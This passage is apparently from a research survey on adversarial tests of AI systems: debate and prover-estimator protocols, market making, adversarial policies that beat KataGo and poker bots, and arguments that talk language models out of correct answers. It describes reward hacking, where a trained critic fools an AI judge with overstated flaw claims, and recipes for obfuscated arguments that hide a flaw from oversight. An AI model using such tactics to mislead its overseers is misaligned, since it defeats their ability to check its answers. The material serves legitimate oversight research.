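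A program can also pass while being far off about every individual. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient tester can tell which from their files. A program that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 passes, even though each prediction is off by 0.5. Someone who knew each patient's fate could win 0.50 per contract by betting against the program, but no efficient tester can win a significant amount. The program has captured everything these testers could have used, which is much more than Foster and Vohra's ignorant forecaster has to do.

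Greater access makes the test much harder to pass. With sample access, the predictor's size only has to grow in proportion to the tester's size and to 1/ε². With oracle access, if the tester can ask q questions, the known construction multiplies the tester's size by q raised to a power that grows with 1/ε². For ten questions and an ε of 0.1, that factor is around 10¹⁰⁰, ignoring constants.

Oracle access is so powerful because the tester can use the predictor's answers in its own computations. If the predictor has to get a set of moderately hard cases right to pass, the tester can ask about those cases and use the answers to check harder ones that it couldn't have solved alone. Those answers help it check still harder cases, and so on. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should be able to query programs used in courts, not just see their past predictions.

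Dwork and colleagues' proof that this gap is unavoidable assumes that counting certain patterns in networks, called cliques, is very slow. Part of the support for that assumption came from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which an OpenAI model refuted in October, as Aaronson (2026) reported. The refutation doesn't by itself provide a fast way to count cliques, but it leaves less reason to think none exists. Dwork and colleagues also prove a weaker result that assumes only that some PSPACE problems have no efficient randomised algorithm, and the refutation doesn't affect that assumption.

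*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) explores how defensive forecasting can achieve outcome indistinguishability in real time. In *Defensive Generation*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) apply defensive forecasting to predicting the next token, or piece of text, from the text so far. Their testers compute a weighted sum of features of the earlier text, with weights that depend on the next token. If the features and weights each have a total size of at most 1, a tester's average results on real and simulated tokens differ by at most 4/√T after T tokens. That is 0.04 after 10,000 tokens and 0.004 after a million.

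The guarantee holds for any text, even text written by an adversary, and the method doesn't need to model how the text was produced. But it covers only the chosen testers. For example, if the features record grammar but not subject matter, the predictions could pass every test without reflecting what the text is about.

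## Debate in which a prover challenges an estimator's probabilities

Most of the tests so far settle bets by observing an outcome or by logic. Neither may be possible when users can't check a model's answer, such as whether a large program has a security flaw. Debate uses a second model as an adversary to direct a human judge to one small step of the answer that the judge can check.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models through debate. Two models take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information.

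Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. One debater says the total is 50,000, with 26,000 from the first half of the list and 24,000 from the second. The judge can confirm that these add up to 50,000. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and the opponent points to one that is wrong. The debater then has to split that half the same way, and so on. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up.

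With perfect play, this kind of debate lets a judge with modest computing power settle any problem in PSPACE. But perfect play may require debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) tested debate with people. Debaters argued about physics problems before judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't locate, even though both knew the conclusion was false. As far as the researchers could tell, such an "obfuscated argument" was possible for every physics question they studied.

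They give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, choose a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and assert two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these assertions is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The dishonest debater can defend each assertion in a similar way with another uncertain statement, which produces four assertions, then eight, and so on, with only one false each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and an opponent who challenges one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the false one.

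A long honest argument looks almost the same to the judge. The judge checks one step and finds it correct, while the opponent insists there must be a mistake elsewhere.

Better scoring doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano had already stopped declaring a winner on each claim, because that rewards overconfidence. If a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true and a dishonest debater says 99.99 percent, the dishonest debater is closer to the truth 98 percent of the time. Under the log score, the honest debater scores 0.086 higher on average. But an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

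Writing out the whole argument would remove the need to search for the flaw, but this works only for short arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short for an AI may still take far too many steps when written in a form people can follow.

### The prover's bets

Prover-estimator debate gives the opponent an easier task. It doesn't have to find the flaw, only to say how likely each step is to be wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the protocol, which works roughly like this:

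1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator names a price for "yes".
2. The prover bets that the estimator's price for the current claim is too low or too high, or declines to bet.
3. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims that together determine whether it is true.
4. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, which also sets a price for each subclaim.
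5. A random draw from these probabilities decides which subclaims count as true for the moment, and this settles the bet from step 2.
6. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the current claim.

At the bottom, the current claim is simple enough for a human to check, and the human's verdict settles the last bet.

Number the rounds from d down to 0. In round k the prover receives

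$$R_k = \frac{a_k\,(v_k - p_k)}{\rho^k},$$

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here $p_k$ is the estimator's price for the current claim. The prover's bet $a_k$ is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for no bet. The outcome $v_k$ is 1 if the drawn subclaims make the claim true and 0 if they don't, and $v_0$ is the human's verdict. This is the usual profit on one contract, divided by $\rho^k$. The number ρ is larger than 1 in any interesting case, so the stakes grow as the debate approaches the human. The prover also receives $1/\rho^{d+1}$ at the start if a random draw from the estimator's first price matches the prover's answer.

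The prover can therefore win in two ways. The estimator's own later prices settle the early bets, so the prover profits from them when the estimator is inconsistent, as an arbitrageur would. The prover profits from the last bet when the estimator is wrong about something a human can verify.

### A small tree with numbers

Suppose the claim is that a drug worked in at least two of three trials. The prover knows it worked in all three, but a human has time to check the records of only one. There is one split, so d = 1, and ρ = 1.5 for this claim. The prover says the claim is true and bets that any price below 1 is too low.

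An honest estimator prices everything at 1. The prover collects the starting reward of 1/1.5², or 0.44, and wins nothing more.

Now suppose the estimator prices the main claim at only 0.4. The starting reward falls to 0.18 on average, but the estimator has to do something about the three trials:

- If it prices each trial at 1, its prices now imply that the main claim is certain. The prover's first bet wins 0.6/1.5 = 0.40.
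- It can keep its story consistent by saying there is a 60 percent chance that the drug failed in exactly two of the trials, without saying which two. Each trial then has a price of 0.6. The first bet wins nothing on average, but the human confirms that the drug worked in the chosen trial, and the last bet wins 0.40.

| Estimator's prices | Starting reward | Bet on the main claim | Bet on one trial | Prover's average total |
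|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for everything | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.4, then 1 for each trial | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.4, then 0.6 for each trial | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Understating the price costs the estimator 0.13 either way. It can postpone the loss but can't avoid it.

This works because the claim can be true even if the drug failed in one trial. If the claim were that the drug worked in all three, the estimator could justify a price of 0.4 by assigning each trial only a small chance of failure. It would assign a 60 percent chance to the drug having failed in exactly one trial, and price each trial at 0.8. The last bet would then win only 0.20, for a total of 0.38, and the estimator would profit from its unjustifiably low prices. To prevent this, the designer has to raise ρ to 3, which reduces the honest prover's guaranteed reward from 0.44 to 0.11.

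### How the estimator answers an obfuscated argument

In one example, a huge number is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't find its factors. A dishonest prover claims that it is prime, divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. One of these ten subclaims is false. We assume that the smaller factor is equally likely to be in any of the ranges and that neither side can work out which one contains it.

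In an ordinary debate, the opponent has to guess which range contains the factor and will be right one time in ten. If the prover keeps dividing ranges for ten rounds, the opponent's chance of guessing right every time is one in ten billion.

The estimator doesn't have to pick. It assigns probability 0 to "the number is prime", 0.9 to each of the ten subclaims, and 1 to exactly one subclaim being false. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover wins nothing from the first bet. If the prover then bets that the probability of one subclaim is too low, it gains 0.10 nine times in ten and loses 0.90 the other time, for an average of zero. The prover also gets no starting reward, because the estimator's first probability was 0.

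### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the claim. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the resulting answer to the claim must be wrong with probability at most ρε, no matter how the errors are correlated.

For example, suppose two thirds of the published studies on a drug support it, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 no matter how many studies there are. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10.

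This definition corrects an error in the paper's first version (2025), which used conditional probabilities and had a faulty main theorem. The corrected theorem has two parts.

**An honest prover can win.** If the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim in its argument and the argument is stable, the prover earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power.

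**A dishonest prover can't do as well.** For any given prover, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to

$$\frac{\text{share of questions the prover answers correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where η is an error that the estimator can reduce with more computation. This half doesn't require stability. A prover that lies on a tenth of the questions can earn at most 90 percent of the honest reward, plus η.

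To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use outcome indistinguishability, with the prover as the tester. They correct the estimator's probabilities repeatedly, as Dwork and colleagues corrected their predictor, until the prover can't distinguish them from the truth.

The estimator may use up to about

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

operations, ignoring constants, where q is the number of subclaims in each split and n is the length of the question. Each operation may consult the prover. The paper describes this effort as comparable to the prover's, but the bound can be enormous. With three subclaims per split, ten levels, ρ = 1.5 and η at a tenth of the honest reward, it is about 10¹¹ times the length of the question. Having ten subclaims per split would multiply it by another seven million, because the estimator has to price every combination. An estimator might need far less in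 practice, but the theorem doesn't promise that.

The proof does not provide a way to find the estimator, because each correction compares the prices with the truth, which nobody knows. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similarly good estimator. The paper recommends updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, since the guarantee assumes that the estimator has adapted to the prover's strategy.

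The protocol's usefulness in training depends on stability. If a tree with three branches at each of ten levels contains a single hidden flaw, a random search would find it about once in 59,000 debates. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to give a useful training signal, where $d$ is the tree's depth. For this tree, that is about 60 debates if $\rho$ is 1.5, but if $\rho$ is 3, the protocol is no better than random search.

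Many sound arguments aren't stable. A mathematical proof, for example, usually fails if any one step fails, so an estimator can defeat it by doubting every step slightly. The protocol rejects such arguments because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove their mathematical subclaims in a proof checker such as Lean and leave only claims based on uncertain evidence to the estimator.

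### Predicting where the judge will end up

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes a different way of turning debate into a market. A model predicts what a human will think of a claim after hearing the relevant arguments. An adversary then looks for an argument that will move the human as far as possible from that prediction, and the model predicts again after seeing the new argument. When the predictions stop changing, the developer keeps the model and discards the adversary.

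The prediction is like the price of a contract that pays the human's final credence in dollars. Suppose the price is $0.40 and the adversary knows an argument that will bring the human's credence to 0.7. The adversary can buy 2.5 contracts for a dollar, and they will be worth $1.75. A stable price means the adversary has no arguments left that would change the human's mind.

A model that can't be exploited in this market can predict how arguments will change a person's beliefs, but whether its predictions also match the truth depends on the person. Hubinger acknowledges that if a false argument is persuasive and nobody offers a convincing rebuttal, the accurate prediction is that the person will believe something false. He hopes to reduce this risk by letting the adversary question earlier copies of itself and rewarding it for exposing their lies.

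The adversary must also choose each argument only for its immediate effect. Otherwise it could release its information in small pieces to collect more reward, much as a trader with several turns in a market can profit by bluffing.

A critic in the discussion below the proposal argued that market making can't handle questions as complex as those debate can handle. In the critic's example, a human adding up 1,024 numbers would have to see all of them, because the human would have no reason to trust the adversary's claim about half the list. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the model's own predictions for the two halves. If those predictions were wrong, the adversary could have profited from correcting them. The same holds for every smaller part of the list, down to single numbers.

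That reply requires every argument to rest on simpler ones. Otherwise the model could justify "8 − 5 = 2" by its belief that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify that belief by 8 − 5 = 2. Arithmetic has a natural order from simple to complex, but it is much less clear what the simpler cases would be in a question about politics or medicine.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models over up to ten rounds of argument and prediction on questions with known answers. Qwen3 8B improved on the accuracy of its first answer by 11 to 18 percentage points on all five tests, but GPT-OSS-120B lost accuracy on four. Llama 70B gained 17 points on a test of common misconceptions and lost slightly on two tests of moral judgment.

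These experiments left out much of Hubinger's proposal. No human took part, and the same model played both predictor and adversary, so the experiments tested whether a model improves its answers after arguing with itself. Holmes had earlier shown, in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, that open-weight models could play these roles, also without training them for it.

### Do debates help weaker judges?

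The early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a long text that the judge couldn't read. Human judges were more accurate after a debate than after "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong.

Hiding a text from the judge gives the debater more information but not better reasoning. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate with and without a hidden text. Debate beat letting the judge answer alone when a text was hidden, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. When the debaters could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted the wrong answer less often after a debate than after consultancy.

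Newer results suggest that the judge has to be fairly capable. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with consultancy on code, logic and math in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an analysis updated in June 2026, and found that debate helped when the judge was above a certain level of ability. The successful pairs included Claude Opus 4.6 debating before Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro before Gemini 3 Flash. These judges aren't far behind the debaters, so the results are weak evidence about how well a person could judge a debate between much stronger systems.

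A judge's mistakes matter more when developers use its verdicts to train a model, because the model learns to exploit those mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind on competition math. One model proposed solutions, and a language model judged them without seeing the correct answers. The judge's approval kept rising during training, but the solutions' accuracy soon peaked and then fell.

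The team then added a second model whose reward depended on convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy rose higher and stayed there. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the best accuracy from training on the judge's verdicts alone and the best from training on the correct answers. If those two figures were 60 and 80 percent, for example, debate would have reached about 69 percent.

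The critic improved the solutions even though its criticism was often unreliable. It pointed out real mistakes, but its critiques also used bold and capital letters and claimed that the solution had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In preliminary runs without a limit on critique length, it fooled the judge so well that the solver's accuracy collapsed. A win for this critic was weak evidence that the solution was wrong, because the critic could win by exploiting the judge's ignorance as well as the solver's.

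It's also unclear how much the critic has to adapt. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* simulated training by generating several candidate responses and keeping the most successful. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters and weaker judges, choosing the best of ten raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percent. But optimizing the solver against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimizing both. Most of the benefit seemed to come from having any critique, rather than from a critic that kept searching for new weaknesses.

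In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in the prover-estimator protocol. The models debated questions about passages that were often thousands of words long, and a stronger model stood in for the human at the bottom of each debate. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on its Brier score after every batch of debates and updated the prover once every five batches.

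Neither the prover nor the estimator learned reliably. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent. Its prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover behaved much as it had before training. In one transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they should have supported, and the estimator gave everything a probability near 0.5.

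Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, and say that it isn't just a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't seem strong enough to support this, because all the models were small, the debates were shallow, and the strong model's verdicts were noisy. The experiment also didn't test deliberately obfuscated arguments. It does show that the right incentives aren't enough if the players can't write sensible subclaims or estimate their probabilities.

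### What a failed challenge shows about the estimator

Guan and Hou's provers seldom won, even though the estimators clearly didn't know the answers. A prover can fail because it is weak, so an estimator's low losses are evidence of knowledge only if the prover has shown that it can exploit bad probabilities.

Even a capable prover may fail for different reasons. Return to the ten ranges, one of which contains the smaller factor, and look at the prover's bet on a single range:

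| Who knows which range contains the factor? | Estimator's prices | Prover's best average win | Estimator's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 for all ten | 0 | 0.09 |
| Only the prover | 0.9 for all ten | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0 for the false subclaim, 1 for the others | 0 | 0 |

The estimator's prices and knowledge are the same in the first two rows, and only the prover's knowledge changes. The prover wins nothing in the first and last rows, although the estimator knows the factor's range only in the last. As with the remote digits of π, a bettor with more computing power could profit from the first estimator but not from the last.

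The second row also shows why the estimator needs access to the prover's abilities. A prover that knows where it has hidden a flaw can make a false claim, lead the debate to the flawed subclaim, and bet that the estimator's probability for it is too high. Under the theorem, the prover can't profit this way on average because the estimator can consult it while setting probabilities.

A failed challenge is more informative when the examiner knows that the prover had the means to win. A prover that knows a claim is true, can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument should be able to exploit a probability that is too low, so if it fails, the estimate was probably about right. Without a stable argument, the same prover may fail because the estimator assigned a little doubt to each of many steps.

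Some knowledge may be impossible to express as an argument. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between what a model can establish step by step and what it has learned from patterns in data. A physicist may be 90 percent sure of an answer because similar problems have worked out that way, without being able to justify each step to a layperson. A model with this kind of knowledge could be right about the main claim and still lose a debate over the subclaims.

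An examiner could separate some of these cases by planting a flaw and telling the prover where it is. If the prover then wins 0.90, the estimator didn't know which step was false. If the estimator instead gave that step a probability near 0 and the others probabilities near 1, without any hint from the prover, it must have found the flaw itself.

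## Go and poker programs beaten by opponents built to exploit them

In Go and poker, the rules decide who won, so an opponent can't win because a judge made a mistake, as a critic can in debate. The winner can also play other opponents, which is a simple way to check whether it understands the game better than the loser.

### What a best response can win

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The value of the game, v*, is the average result that a perfect player can guarantee. A best response is the strategy that does best against one particular opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define the exploitability of a strategy π as the amount by which its result against a best response falls short of the game's value:

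$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma} v(\pi, \sigma),$$

where v(π, σ) is the average result of playing π against σ. The adversary class here is every legal strategy, including those designed with full knowledge of π.

Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Someone who plays rock 60 percent of the time, and paper and scissors 20 percent each, loses 0.4 a round on average to an opponent who always plays paper. Someone who plays each a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. But these two players break even on average against each other, so their head-to-head results don't show that one is more exploitable.

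The same thing happens in more complicated games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes programs for a digital card game that were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against a learner trained to exploit them. This result comes from only one training run for each program.

Calculating exploitability exactly requires going through the whole game. This is barely feasible for the simplest form of Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for no-limit hold'em (10¹⁶⁰) or Go (10¹⁷⁰). Researchers therefore build an exploiter and measure how much it wins. Because the exploiter must follow the rules of the game, it can't win more on average than a best response would, so its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

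Once the opponent's strategy is fixed, finding a good exploiter is an ordinary learning problem. In a small poker game against a player who moved at random, Timbers and colleagues' neural network won 86 percent of what an exact best response would have won. In large games, nobody knows how much more an exploiter could have won. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that exploiters won only about 0.25 units a round from the later versions of a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, but notes that a better exploiter might have won more.

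### Poker programs that lose more than a player who always folds

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards, share up to five public ones, and can bet as much as they have. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested leading programs with an exploiter called local best response. It can look up how likely the program is to take any action with any hand, but it can't see the program's cards. It works as follows:

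1. At the start, treat every hand the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the program's actions, update these probabilities with Bayes' rule.
3. For each possible bet, calculate the chance that the program folds and, if it doesn't, the chance of having the better hand at the end.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected gain, assuming that nobody bets again.

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the exploiter has a 55 percent chance of winning it if nobody bets. Checking (declining to bet) is worth 5.5 chips. If the exploiter bets 10, the program folds 40 percent of the time. The program calls with its stronger hands, so the exploiter has only a 45 percent chance of winning against them. The bet is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 10) = 6.1 chips, so the exploiter bets.

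The table gives the most that local best response won, in big blinds per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

| Program | Won by local best response |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2013) | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean (2014) | 4.79 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 4.02 |
| Act1 (2016) | 3.30 |
| Folding every hand | 0.75 |

Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where the winning margin in each match among the top three was less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Slumbot had beaten Act1 but lost more to the exploiter than Act1 did.

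The four programs treated hands of similar strength as identical to make the game manageable, and most of their losses came from this simplification. When the exploiter used only bet sizes that the Hyperborean programs were built to handle, it still won almost as much or slightly more.

By this measure, Slumbot is worse than a player who folds every hand. But Slumbot lost only about 0.01 big blinds per hand to the competition's strongest programs, while a player who always folds loses 0.75 to anyone who keeps betting. Folding limits losses to a perfect opponent, much as a wide spread protects an ignorant bookmaker.

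The lower bound can also be far too low. Lisý and Bowling tested another program that distinguished every hand but planned for only a few bet sizes. Using the same bet sizes, local best response lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, although a true best response would have won 0.09. With other bet sizes, local best response won 2.40. Local best response is also greedy, and it won only 0.76 from Slumbot when it could bet from the start, but 3.76 when it had to wait until the third round. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) found that waiting no longer helped against a newer version of Slumbot.

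These failures matter for interpreting the results in *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). The program beat professional players by an average of 0.49 big blinds per hand over about 45,000 hands. Local best response, used to test the program for weaknesses, lost to it by at least 0.35 big blinds per hand in every reported setting. DeepStack was clearly harder to exploit than the earlier programs, but a more thorough exploiter might still have beaten it.

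### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

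The researchers froze KataGo and trained a new network to beat it, starting from random play. This adversary learned only from its own moves. During its search, it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's likely replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It first played early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones with more search as its win rate rose.

The adversary first learned to make KataGo pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and left a few stones scattered through KataGo's much larger territory. Human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them, but under the computer rules KataGo got no points for the territory around them. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. These wins depended on the scoring rules, and a simple ban on early passing stopped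 them completely.

Training against the repaired program produced a more serious exploit. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring to capture it. In Go, a player captures stones by filling every empty point next to them. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. If contracts were priced at this estimate, someone who knew the trick could spend less than 0.01 on a contract that pays 1 if the adversary wins.

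The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

It also won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played. After studying the adversary's games, a Go expert on the team won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

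The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but ordinary club players beat the adversary because the ring tactic doesn't work on them.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. By May 2023, the new network played without search and beat the original adversary in 94.1 percent of games, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after more training against the repaired networks, the adversary won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

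Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of this defense and tried two others. In one, they alternately trained KataGo and the adversary against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a strong Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small neighborhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it might learn a local way of judging whether stones are safe that fails for large rings. A vision transformer can compare distant points directly.

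| Defense | Win rate of an earlier adversary | Win rate of an adversary trained against the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 0% (32 visits) | 47% (4,096 visits) |
| The same, December 2023 | – | 65% (4,096 visits) |
| The same, May 2024 | – | 56% (65,536 visits) |
| Nine rounds of training | under 5% (256 visits) | 42% (65,536 visits) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

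Each defense worked against a fixed adversary but failed against one that could adapt. The defenses still made attacks harder, especially when the program searched more. The December 2023 network lost 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits but only 27 percent at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organization FAR.AI. A separate adversary trained against the program from the nine-round experiment won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, already a superhuman setting, but only 4 percent at 4,096.

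Most of the successful attacks still used a ring. KataGo's developer noted this about two of the new variants in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*. The exception was the "gift attack", which won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input includes the moves the rule forbids.

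In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a newer design that combines the two types of network. In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, the original adversary won 24 percent, compared with 70 percent against a similar network without the transformer parts. The researchers didn't train a new adversary against this design. Judging by the table, a new adversary would probably win more often.

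The trick apparently still works. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Ke Jie, one of the professionals who lost to AlphaGo, said people could beat top programs by "playing dumb", even with a nine-stone handicap in the program's favor. The report doesn't identify the program or its settings, so it doesn't show how well the latest defenses work.

### Beating KataGo without knowing more about Go

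The adversary can beat KataGo without being a better Go player. It exploits one kind of position that KataGo gets wrong, and it can steer the game into that position. Its advantage is narrow, like that of the trader who knew the weather on only ten days, but the trader could not choose when those days came.

Suppose dangerous rings appear in one ordinary game in 10,000. Fixing KataGo's mistake would then change the result of at most 0.01 percent of ordinary games, too few to notice in its win rate. An adversary that can produce a ring in nearly every game uses the same mistake to win 97 percent of the time. Self-play is unlikely to correct the mistake either, since both sides misjudge the ring and neither has much reason to build one. The chess program Leela's inconsistent evaluations were also rare in random positions and much easier to find with a deliberate search.

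A match in July 2026 shows roughly how much the trick helps. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. He had a two-stone head start in each game, worth about 17 points. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and couldn't compute during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin won the second game by simplifying the position early and protecting his lead. The best human player needed two extra stones to win by conventional means, while a weaker player using the ring could beat KataGo after giving it nine. That gap is very large, though the KataGo versions and settings differed.

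Exploitability alone doesn't distinguish a strong program with one particular weakness from a program that is weak in general. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how hard the exploit is to learn. Tseng and colleagues do this by reporting the computation needed to train each adversary and checking whether extra search protects the program. They also ask whether a human would have made the same mistake.

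### Is the ring an isolated bug?

Tseng and colleagues argue that KataGo's mistake with the ring shows a failure to represent something that amateurs easily learn. Judging whether a group of stones is safe is one of the most basic skills in Go, and a player who can't do it for an unusual shape like the ring has only partly understood the idea. The mistake is also unlikely to be bad luck, because an opponent can trigger it at will.

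The failed repairs support this view. To a human, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to defend against. KataGo learned to handle the examples it trained on but kept losing to variants, as if it had memorized cases instead of learning the general principle.

There is also some evidence for a narrower fault. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on a ring with its activity on an almost identical position without one, and found the clearest differences in a few channels of a single layer. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* wrote that KataGo might either almost have the right concept, with one or two bugs that more training could fix, or have a vast number of errors that new adversaries will keep finding. The evidence from the channels fits the first possibility, but the gift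 attack fits the second.

The counter-view seems right about rings, but an amateur who judges every ring correctly still knows less Go than KataGo and would lose an ordinary game to it. To check whether a repair has taught KataGo the concept, an examiner could train it on some kinds of ring and test it on other kinds found by a new adversary. None of the defenses that Tseng and colleagues tried passed a test like this.

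## Stronger language models against weaker ones in argument and bargaining

An opponent can beat KataGo by steering it into one kind of position that it misjudges. Language models have a similar weakness in conversation, where a short argument can make them abandon a correct answer. When two models bargain over prices, the stronger one usually gets the better deal. But a model can lose an argument or overpay without knowing less than its opponent, so a loss is evidence of ignorance only if the experiment rules out other causes.

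### Arguing a model out of a correct answer

In *The Earth is Flat because…*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked five models simple multiple-choice questions, such as which character in the Bible was swallowed by a whale. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly. They then told the model that a wrong answer was true (Noah instead of Jonah) and followed up with up to three more messages. Some messages just repeated the claim, while others made longer appeals written by GPT-4. After each message they asked the question again, but kept this check out of the conversation.

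Within four turns, GPT-4 switched to a wrong answer on 20.7 percent of the questions, ChatGPT on 50.1 percent and Llama-2-7B on 78.2 percent. Repetition hardly affected GPT-4, and messages with made-up evidence and reasoning usually worked best. The researchers also estimated Llama-2-7B's confidence from the probability of its answer token. The model tended to keep the answers it had been most confident of, but a single false message lowered its confidence in many of those too. After four turns, its confidence had fallen further in some of the answers it kept and risen in others.

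Those models are obsolete, but newer ones also give up correct answers. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, repeated the experiment with six models and yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hateful posts. They chose questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95 percent confidence, and counted a changed answer only if the tested model's first answer was right.

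In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) challenged each correct answer once. In one session, they told a model to write an argument for a wrong answer to a question from the MMLU exam. In a new session, the same model answered the question and, if it was right, read the argument and answered again. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the results may overstate how easily the models abandon correct answers in normal use.

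| Experiment | Persuader | Turns | Flipped least | Flipped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
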